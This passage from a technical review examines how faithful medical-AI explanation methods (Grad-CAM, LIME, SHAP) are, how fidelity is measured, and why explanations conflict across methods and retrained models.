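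A highlighted region of lung could therefore mean a lesion, a drain or a texture. Suppose a network learns to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the patients already have a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The network might learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. Because the tube lies close to the trapped air, a 10 by 10 heatmap could highlight the correct part of the chest in either case. Someone would have to edit the tube out of the X-ray and run the network again to find out whether it relies on the tube.

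Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmap locates a cat easily but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiply it by a finer, pixel-level map, which brings out the stripes and pointed ears. This helps when a feature is as easy to recognize as stripes, but the viewer still has to identify it. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the weights clustered on what seemed to be lesions, positive around the edge and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. This is a reasonable interpretation, but they also say that their method doesn't address how features interact or what logic the network follows.

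A network restricted to the right organ can still rely on the wrong evidence. Draelos and Carin penalized their network during training for using regions where an abnormality can't occur, and reported a 33% improvement in how well its evidence stayed within the right organs. But this penalty wouldn't apply if the network relied on a drain inside the correct lung.

Heatmaps, like LIME, have difficulty showing whether a model uses a property of the whole image, such as a film's exposure. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that heatmaps led people to notice the highlighted features and name them as important. According to the study, people may then overlook contrast or brightness. Both could easily vary between X-rays taken on different hospitals' machines.

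The location a heatmap highlights is sometimes enough to tell what the model used, as when it highlights the hospital's tag on the image. Not knowing what the model used within the highlighted region matters most when that region is exactly where the disease would be.

### Vision transformers

Many newer imaging models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token, a list of numbers. Its layers then repeatedly mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. The standard version adds a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. Chapagai and colleagues' transformer has 400 patch tokens and one class token, and only the class token goes into the final linear layer.

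This removes the basis for the identity, because the network doesn't average the patches and so no map of patch values has to add up to the score. The patch tokens that leave the last layer have no influence on the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Developers therefore take the tokens from an earlier point. Chapagai and colleagues used those that enter the last attention layer, where the class token can still take information from them. By then, earlier layers have mixed information between patches, so the token for a patch of lung may carry information about the hospital's tag.

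Researchers can take the tokens from many other places and weight them in several ways. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard transformer. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others nearly everything else. A researcher could pick the most convincing map, knowingly or not, and still report it as "Grad-CAM". Of 175 papers that applied such methods to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their version or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method.

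Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap of a chest X-ray concentrated on the chest and compared the results across methods. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's correlation with LIME and SHAP was only 0.08 to 0.22, while LIME and SHAP correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. This suggests that Grad-CAM was the weak method but doesn't prove it, because on the convolutional network LIME was often the one that disagreed with the others.

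Other results are more favourable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 everyday photographs. On a standard transformer, 56% of Grad-CAM's heat fell on the object, compared with 58% on a convolutional network and 18% for a random map. But the transformer's maps changed about seven times as much as the convolutional network's when the image was altered slightly. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with an attention-based method on blood-cell and breast-ultrasound images. The most faithful and best-localised maps came from Grad-CAM on DINO, a transformer pre-trained without labels.

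Grad-CAM can work well on a transformer, but its success on convolutional networks poorly predicts when it will. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they located the object, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Some transformers average their patch tokens before a final linear layer, which restores the identity, but the averaged tokens still contain information from other parts of the image.

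## How fidelity is measured

A trained network contains no list of true feature weights, so nobody can check a heatmap or a bar chart against the right answer. To compare the fidelity of explanations, researchers usually change the patient's features, run the model again and compare the new output with what each explanation's weights implied. Other tests change the model's parameters, or use a model simple enough to understand directly. An explanation method can do well on one test and badly on another.

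### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, software removes a patient's features one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, and tracks the predicted risk. In an insertion test, it starts from the reference input and adds the features back in the same order. If the weights are in the right order, the risk should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The usual score is the area under the curve of risk against the share of features removed or added, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

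The pneumonia patient with both findings has only two possible orders:

| Order | Risk during deletion | Deletion area | Risk during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shadow, then fever | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.45 |
| fever, then shadow | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both tests depend only on the order of the features, so an explanation that ranks the shadow first passes. SHAP's weights of 0.30 for fever and 0.50 for the shadow get the same score as 0.50 and 0.70, and so would 0.01 and 0.79. A doctor who saw the last pair would wrongly conclude that fever hardly matters.

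Infidelity, a measure that Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does take the size of the weights into account. For each change to the input, it compares the fall in output that the weights imply with the actual fall, and squares the difference. With removals as the changes, the pneumonia patient gives these results:

| Weights (fever, shadow) | Implied fall without fever (actual 0.50) | Without shadow (actual 0.70) | Without both (actual 0.80) | Mean squared error |
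|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.027 |
| 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.053 |
| 0.37, 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.018 |
| 0.01, 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.083 |

No pair of weights can bring the error to zero, because 0.40 of the risk appears only when both findings are present.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Studies of text and patient records often use two scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features are kept. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

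With the shadow as the single top feature, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Keeping only the shadow leaves a risk of 0.40, so the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. This is the better of the two possible one-feature scores, since keeping only fever gives 0.70. Both scores are poor because the model needs both findings to reach 0.90. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the score of another ranking, preferably a random one.

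Removing a feature the model uses may barely change its output if other features carry the same information. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In one test case, a short emergency note described a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care, and removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01 because the remaining words still pointed to a stroke. A ranking that correctly put "droop" first would therefore score almost nothing for that word. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one alone did even worse, putting "glasses" and "arrived" among the top five. Delaunay reduces the problem by averaging the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and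 50% of words.

### Inputs unlike any patient

The main objection to all of these scores is that deleting features produces inputs unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Suppose a network trained on complete chest films returns a low risk for any film with a large grey square on it. Greying out any region would then lower the risk, so a heatmap that highlighted that region would look faithful whether or not the network had used it. The pneumonia model avoids this problem because all four of its possible inputs describe ordinary patients.

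Delaunay's audit shows how much the method of removing words can affect the score. For one small model, Delaunay scored the same word rankings on 40 emergency notes both by deleting words and by replacing them with a placeholder symbol that the model had never seen in its initial training. Switching from deletion to the placeholder doubled comprehensiveness for random rankings, from 0.056 to 0.111. The words were no more important than before, so the placeholder itself was probably disturbing the model. For Kernel SHAP, comprehensiveness fell from 0.453 to 0.426. Kernel SHAP's advantage over random rankings shrank by about a fifth but remained large.

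One fix is to use more natural replacements. In an image, software can blur a region instead of blacking it out, although a blurred lung may still show some of the disease. In text, a language model can rewrite the sentence without the word. Delaunay notes that these rewrites are more grammatical but vary from run to run. They can also introduce new evidence, since the model has to put something in place of the missing symptom to keep the sentence fluent.

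Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough fix in 2019. They remove the highest-ranked features from every training and test case, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on cases with features removed, the gaps in the test cases are no longer unlike its training data.

Retraining a model without the features an explanation ranks highest measures those features' predictive value, not whether the original model's output depends on them. If a bleeding model uses only haemoglobin, an explanation that correctly gives haemoglobin all the weight fails the test, because the retrained model can switch to haematocrit and lose hardly any accuracy. The pattern of removed features can also reveal the diagnosis. If a heatmap method always removes a heart-shaped region from images of patients with enlarged hearts, the new network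 can learn to recognise the shape of the hole. Retraining also takes far more computing time, because each explanation method needs a separate model for each share of features removed.

### Scoring a method on the changes that produced it

LIME and SHAP get their weights by removing features and recording the output. Deletion, comprehensiveness and infidelity tests check those weights by removing features and recording the output again, so the comparison is partly circular.

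In the infidelity table, the best weights for the three removals are 0.37 and 0.57, because they are the least-squares fit to those removals. LIME gives this patient the same weights when its width is set so that switching off a finding halves a case's weight, so no method can beat it on this test. If the test instead required the weights to add up to 0.80, the best weights would be 0.30 and 0.50, and SHAP would score best. Neither result would show that one method describes the model better, because each method is best at the task its own formula defines.

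Delaunay's audit contains a mild case of this circularity. It compared two versions of Kernel SHAP, one fitted to the model's probabilities and one to the log-odds, a rescaling that stretches out probabilities close to 0 or 1. On all six decision models tested, each version had slightly higher comprehensiveness than the other when comprehensiveness was measured on the scale that version was fitted to. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the direction we would expect from circularity.

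Good scores still have value despite the circularity, because a method that predicts the effect of removing features captures something true about the model, even if some of it concerns strange inputs. The problem is worst when a study uses removal scores to choose between methods that rely on removal and methods that don't.

### Randomising the model's parameters

Another family of tests deliberately damages the model while keeping the patient's data unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues argue that a network's parameters hold everything it learned in training, so an explanation useful for finding faults in the network should change when the parameters change. For example, the gradient of the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to its inputs is (w₁, w₂), so changing the parameters always changes the explanation.

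Researchers can test a heatmap's fidelity by replacing the model's trained parameters with random numbers and drawing the heatmap again. They either randomise one layer after another, starting at the output, until no trained parameters remain, or randomise a single layer and keep the rest. They then compare the new maps with the original, using measures like the correlation between the two rankings of pixels. In a related test, they shuffle the diagnoses in the training data, train a network on them and check whether its maps differ from those of the properly trained network.

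The test exists because a map can look convincing without depending on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that an edge detector produces a visually coherent picture unrelated to the decision. On a chest film, it would neatly trace the heart and ribs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals, and Guided Grad-CAM is the combined map that brought out the tiger cat's stripes.

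A method can fail this test because of the data rather than a flaw in the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that if each image contains a single object on a plain background, a map from a random network may highlight that object because nothing else is there. The paper's experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, and according to the paper, these results give no reason to prefer one to the other.

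Passing the randomisation test proves little, because a program that used the parameters only to scatter colours at random would also pass, by producing a completely different map for every network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports low similarity between its network's maps before and after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result only rules out a map that does not depend on the parameters.

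### Models with known weights

Researchers can test explanations on a model when they already know which features it uses, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with classifiers limited to ten words. This test needs no retraining and doesn't depend on how the model behaves on unusual inputs.

Measured fidelity depends on what counts as a true weight. Suppose a risk score adds 0.01 for each year of age and 0.05 for each point on a pain scale, and the average patient is 60 with a pain score of 2. For a 90-year-old with a pain score of 3, SHAP gives age 0.30 and pain 0.05. A study that treated the coefficients as the true weights would rank pain first and mark SHAP's order as wrong. If the developer recorded age in decades instead, the age coefficient would become 0.10 and the "true" order would reverse, although every patient would get the same score. Good results on such simple models also may not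 carry over to a deep network.

Delaunay tested known rules in more complex models by adding an instruction to the question. The instruction said, for example, that any note containing the code word "saffron" must count as an emergency. The notes described minor complaints, so when a model obeyed, the code word was almost certainly the reason. The audit measured what share of the top-ranked words were code words, counting only cases where the model had obeyed:

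| Rule | Removing each word alone | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one code word | 100% | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| either of two | 64% | 74% | 98% | 7% |
| any of three | 66% | 49% | 97% | 33% |
| both of two | 97% | 96% | 97% | 24% |

These results strongly support SHAP when clinical findings duplicate each other, as they often do. However, although the results pool six models, they come from only 12 to 25 different notes per rule, and a planted code word is a much clearer signal than a symptom.

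Even correct SHAP weights don't show whether a rule needs both of two code words or only one, because the weights are similar in either case. Four runs of the model can distinguish the two cases by taking the output with both features, subtracting the output with each one alone, and adding the output with neither. For the pneumonia patient, this gives 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.10 = +0.40. A positive result means that the findings reinforce each other, and a negative result means that one can stand in for the other. Delaunay got the right sign in at least 98% of cases.

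One language model correctly predicted 44 of 55 outputs from the audited model with no explanation, 44 with SHAP weights, and 54 with SHAP weights plus the signs for pairs of words, which the weights leave out. Only two of the four predictor models improved this much, but none got more than three extra cases right from the weights alone.

### Overlap with expert annotation

Many imaging studies have a radiologist outline the lesion and measure how much of the heatmap falls inside the outline. This measures plausibility, or how well the heatmap matches the radiologist's judgment, rather than fidelity to the model. If the model relied on the hospital's tag in the image, a heatmap that correctly highlights the tag scores zero, and one that always highlights the lungs still scores well.

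The two properties can even rank methods in opposite orders. Delaunay's emergency notes combine sentences that determine how urgent the case is with neutral filler and, in some notes, alarming but irrelevant remarks. For the small model's choice among three levels of urgency, the results were:

| Method | Top-ranked words in the decisive sentences | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
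| removing each word alone | 55% | 0.197 |
| LIME | 50% | 0.152 |
| Kernel SHAP | 48% | 0.122 |
| random order | 33% | 0.561 |

Of the three methods, a clinician choosing by eye would probably prefer the one that predicts the model's behaviour least accurately. The differences in the middle column are small, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. Overlap with an outline is still useful for checking whether a model uses the right part of the image, but only after another test has shown that the map is faithful.

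### Weights against random rankings

The best evidence for feature weights is that they often beat a random ranking by a wide margin. Deleting features at random also produces strange inputs, so if strangeness alone explained the fall in output, the random ranking should do about as well. A random ranking is an imperfect control, though, because an explanation might pick out exactly the features whose removal makes the input strangest.

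In March 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran this comparison on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They trained three kinds of neural network on diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. Each kind predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which made nine combinations of model and task. For about 1,000 cases per task, they scored each method by comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency, and counted how often it beat random highlighting:

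| Method | Combinations in which it beat random |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for attention | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention works only on networks with attention layers, which limited it to six combinations. It also beat Integrated Gradients in four of them. Neither of these two methods gets its weights by removing features one group at a time, so circularity probably doesn't explain their success.

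LIME's record is much weaker than it looks, because a method would win at least six of nine comparisons about a quarter of the time if each were a coin toss. It would win all nine only once in 512 attempts. The nine combinations share the same database and models, so they aren't independent, but the contrast is clear enough. LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient, which is very few for records with many events. More copies might have helped but would have taken longer. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would already take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP, and they recommend against both for such models. A hospital that explains one patient at a time could ignore the total running time.

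In Delaunay's results on the emergency notes, removing the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered the small model's probability by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.06 for random words. LIME did about as well, at 0.46. The notes were artificial, and the model assigned the correct urgency in only 62% of the full set of 300. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad model.

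An explanation can rank features correctly and still get the sizes of their weights wrong, though. The same audit tested Kernel SHAP on a non-medical task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its comprehensiveness was 0.56, against 0.16 for random words, so it was good at finding the words that mattered. But the median R² of its linear surrogate was only 0.028, meaning the weights accounted for about 3% of the variation in the model's output across the altered texts and were nearly useless for predicting how much those words mattered.

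### Eleven heatmap methods on medical images

The evidence for heatmaps is more mixed. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten medical image datasets, including retinal scans, CT slices, tissue samples and breast ultrasound. The study used a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. It scored only images that the model had classified correctly.

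The best method depended on the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, ranked first on the convolutional network and close to last on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM ranked first on the vision transformer. Occlusion, which covers one small square of the image at a time and records the change in output, ranked first on CLIP. Nishankar and colleagues found similarly poor agreement between networks on photographs.

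These overall ranks call for caution. They average six metrics, one of which measures how much a map changes under slight noise rather than its fidelity. Two others, both measures of how quickly the network recovers as software restores a blurred image, have identical scores throughout the detailed results for photographs, so the average counts one result twice. The summary also gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for photographs on the convolutional network, while the detailed table gives 4.50. The raw scores are a better guide, and they show that the metrics can fail.

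For breast ultrasound on the convolutional network, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of all 11 methods (0.411) but the worst insertion score (0.474). For retinal scans, a variant of Integrated Gradients was also best on deletion and worst on insertion. A researcher who reported only one score could present either method as the most or least faithful of the 11.

The off-distribution problem may explain part of this. For most methods, the deletion area on ultrasound was above 0.8, so the network stayed highly confident while the software removed most of the image. Its outputs on mostly blank images may be a poor guide to how it classifies complete ones. On tissue samples, the vision transformer's deletion scores ranged from 0.389 to 0.391 across 11 methods, so ranking the methods by that metric is meaningless.

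The benchmark uses a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions as its control, instead of a random ranking. This control still uses the network's gradients, so it is harder to beat than chance. All ten other methods had better insertion scores than the control on photographs with the convolutional network, but only one did on breast ultrasound, by 0.880 to 0.868. That is a poor result for methods that developers routinely apply to medical images, but it doesn't show that they do no better than chance.

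### The claim that fidelity is only 30–40%

Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* that LIME and SHAP achieve "only 30–40% fidelity to actual model behavior" in medical imaging. The figure comes from their own meta-analysis of 67 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, which found pooled fidelity of 0.38 for SHAP, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.81 for LIME. The SHAP value falls within the claimed range, but the LIME value contradicts the claim because it is more than twice the range's upper limit.

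Singh and colleagues define fidelity as the correlation between the weights of image regions and the change in the model's output when software covers those regions. A correlation of 0.38 means that the weights account for about 14% of the variation in those changes, not that the explanation is right 38% of the time. The review also states that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases, but an average correlation can't show how many explanations are misleading.

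The choice of measure probably favours LIME, which gives most weight to nearly intact copies of the image. SHAP also gives a lot of weight to copies with almost everything covered, so its weights may not match the effect of covering one region of an intact image. On the hospital records that Fan and colleagues used, where the scores were different, SHAP beat LIME in seven of nine combinations.

Readers also can't trace the pooled values to their sources from the article. It has 38 references, too few to identify 67 studies, and many are about other subjects. The results table gives the number of studies in each medical field but not how many tested each method. Studies could also qualify for the review by reporting stability or accuracy without measuring fidelity. Singh and colleagues offer the raw extraction forms on request. Until someone checks those forms, the 30–40% figure shouldn't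 count as evidence about LIME, and the 0.38 for SHAP is at best an unverified average of correlations from studies that differed widely.

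## Explanations that conflict or change on retraining

Few published models come with a fidelity test, so people often judge explanations by comparing them with one another. If SHAP and LIME rank a patient's laboratory values differently, or a new version of a model gets a different bar chart from the old one, it is natural to suspect that an explanation is wrong. Whether that follows depends on what changed between the two charts:

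| What changed | What stayed the same | Does the difference show that an explanation is unfaithful? |
|---|---|---|
| the explanation method | model, patient | not by itself, because the methods may answer different questions |
| only the method's random samples | model, patient, method | yes, at least one set of weights is off |
| a small detail of the patient's data | model, method | only if the model responds to both versions in the same way |
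| the model, retrained with a new random seed | patient, method, training data | no, because the two models may really differ |

### Two methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. But 24 of the 25 did not think the raw numbers could be compared, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

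Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Six popular methods often produced conflicting explanations on four real datasets. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

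In recent studies of patient records, agreement between explanation methods ranges from full to almost none. SHAP and LIME picked the same top three features in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, which used laboratory values, they shared between one and four of their top five. Random forests had the highest average overlap there (4.0 of 5) and logistic regression the lowest (2.5), so a simple model doesn't guarantee agreement. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11.

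The diabetes study concludes that the methods measure different aspects of relevance. If risk peaks at age 60, for example, a 70-year-old's age can correctly get both a positive SHAP weight and a negative gradient. So even opposite signs don't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Proving that requires testing both against the same change to the input. If one explanation implies that a normal haemoglobin value would halve a patient's risk and the other implies that it wouldn't change it, running the model once with that value shows which is wrong.

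Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also weak evidence of what the model uses, because both run the model on unrealistic inputs and can therefore share an error. The heart-failure study nonetheless calls its three shared features "indisputably the core predictors". *ColonScopeX* (2025), a project on early diagnosis of colorectal cancer, gives clinicians a summary of the features that both methods rank as important. This shortens the list, but it can leave out a feature that the model depends on if only one method detects it.

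### A headline about cancer pathology

On August 31, 2026, the health news site Yesil Science reported in *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* that the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most". The article links to a study published that June with more favourable conclusions.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested three convolutional networks that detect breast-cancer metastases in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The study compared SHAP, Grad-CAM, a refinement called Grad-CAM++ and two versions of LIME. To measure how far two heatmaps overlap, da Silva used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The averages ran from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and one version of LIME, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and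 the other.

da Silva interprets the higher values as convergence, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight. The numbers don't settle whether that is right. Two maps of equal size with a Dice coefficient of 0.71 share 71% of their area, which sounds high. But if each map covered a random half of the patch, they would score about 0.50 by chance, and the study gives no chance level for comparison.

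The headline seems to come from a different result. In the study, Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines best, which is a test of plausibility, while SHAP did best when the software removed the highlighted pixels, which is a test of fidelity. Because the tests measure different qualities, having two winners doesn't mean that the methods contradict each other. Grad-CAM++ also came second on fidelity, with a removal score of 0.57 against 0.61 for SHAP, even though Yesil Science says developers can't have both qualities in one tool.

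### Running the same method twice

For a fixed model, patient and set of reference inputs, each feature has one exact Shapley value. If two runs of the software estimate it at 0.30 and 0.50, at least one is off by 0.10 or more. Variation between repeat runs is therefore estimation error, although runs that agree could still all be wrong.

*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, reports that LIME's explanations generally vary more than SHAP's across repeated runs on the same electrocardiogram data. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that LIME is unstable for patients who resemble few others in the data and for those near the model's decision boundary. Doctors may well want explanations most for these patients.

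*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) examined explanations of a random forest that predicts income from census records. Across repeat runs for the same 120 people, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP. Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bins without retraining the forest. Kernel SHAP's weight for age changed by more than its repeat-run noise in all six settings, while LIME's did in only two. Depending on the setting, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP weight for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

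Patel proves that binning has exactly the same effect on Kernel SHAP as changing the ages of the person and of the reference group. With three bins of equal width, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than about 41. A 40-year-old was in effect entered as a 29-year-old, so a change in the weight for age is expected and is not a fault in SHAP, and the ranking of the features hardly changed.

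A faithful explanation can also change sharply when a patient's data change only slightly. In the sepsis model that adds 0.20 to the risk once lactate passes 4 mmol/L, the explanation should differ sharply between a patient at 3.9 and one at 4.1. Such a difference is suspicious only if the model responds in nearly the same way to both patients and to altered copies of them.

### Models that agree on the diagnosis but not on the weights

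In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three networks of different designs classified lung cancer images. Their predictions correlated at 0.99 or more, but their LIME explanations correlated at 0.22 to 0.25. LIME's sampling noise may account for some of that gap. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed, and 8.0% of the pairs had none of the three in common.

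Explanations can also change with the proportion of cases in the training data. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, trained models of lung cancer risk on British primary-care records. Every training set had 13,460 patients, but the share with cancer ranged from 50% down to 0.6%. The lists of top ten features from both LIME and SHAP changed with that share. Two of the three types of model also became less accurate when cancer cases were rare, so the models being compared were not all equally good. The changes are still a practical concern because developers often rebalance the data when a disease is rare.

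In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) separated sampling noise from real differences between models. They used a public breast cancer dataset with 30 features, or 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and a larger reference sample cut this to 4%. Across 20 networks trained from different random starting points, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Most of the variation therefore came from the models, and each ranking could be faithful to its own network.

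### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

The main result of Caraker and colleagues, from May 2026, is that this conflict has no perfect solution. They define three properties of a feature ranking:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own weights do.
- Stable: it is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to weights that add up to the prediction.)

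To prove this, suppose that two equally good models for diagnosing internal bleeding use haemoglobin and haematocrit, but model A gives more weight to haemoglobin and model B to haematocrit. A complete ranking has to rank one above the other. If it ranks haemoglobin higher and is stable, it does so for both models, so it is not faithful to model B. Likewise, a stable ranking that puts haematocrit higher is not faithful to model A.

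Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The core theorem assumes only that two such models exist. The full work contains 305 verified theorems and lemmas, some of which rest on further assumptions about how models train. The checking also exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions. Lean can't show that real models swap correlated features, so the theorem's practical importance depends on experiments.

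Swaps can be expected in gradient-boosted trees, where each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on haemoglobin, it captures most of the information that the two values share, so haematocrit adds little. With another random seed, haematocrit may come first. In an idealised calculation, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the weight of the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9, but real boosted trees showed ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

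In the breast cancer data, two features describe the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei in a sample, and their correlation is 0.98. Across 50 boosted-tree models, their order in the global SHAP ranking had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. High correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because its two features differ clearly in importance.

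Part of this instability came from the experiment itself. When each model had its own test patients, 37% of all pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when every model had the same test patients. The boosting software produces identical models for every seed if it uses all the rows and columns for each tree. Swaps then appear only when something else changes, such as the training patients.

### Instability in 68% of datasets

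Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 52 of the datasets (68%). They counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of correlated features switched order in more than 10% of the models, so the 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. A dataset with many pairs is more likely to meet this threshold. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

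They consider the 68% figure conservative because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But using so few models can also produce false alarms. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% would fail the test 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%.

In a separate count, six of nine healthcare datasets were unstable. One of the nine is about software defects and another is about the biodegradation of chemicals, rather than patients.

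### Averaging over retrained models

Because no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's SHAP importance over them. If the gap in importance between two features is small compared with how much it varies from model to model, DASH reports a tie. In simulated data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to about 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference.

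Averaging over 25 models is not always enough. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the flip rate was still 29.8%, and by the researchers' own formula, about 120 models are needed. They report a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones.

A more basic objection is that the average may not describe the model the hospital uses. Suppose one bleeding model uses only haemoglobin and another only haematocrit. Averaging their explanations gives each measurement half the credit, which is wrong for both models. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit. They say DASH describes what a type of model tends to learn from the data, and that someone debugging a deployed model should look at that model's own SHAP values, which should carry a warning about instability.

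A hospital could avoid this objection by averaging the models' predictions as well as their explanations. Shapley values are additive, so if it used the mean prediction of 25 models, the mean of their SHAP weights for a patient would exactly equal the combined model's weights. This would require training 25 models instead of one, and a hospital that buys a finished product can't retrain it.

### When two laboratory values swap places

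Suppose haemoglobin ranked above haematocrit in last year's version of a bleeding model and ranks below it in this year's. The hospital should first rerun the explanation on each version. If the order also changes between runs on the same version, the explanation software needs more samples, and the swap is not evidence that the two versions differ.

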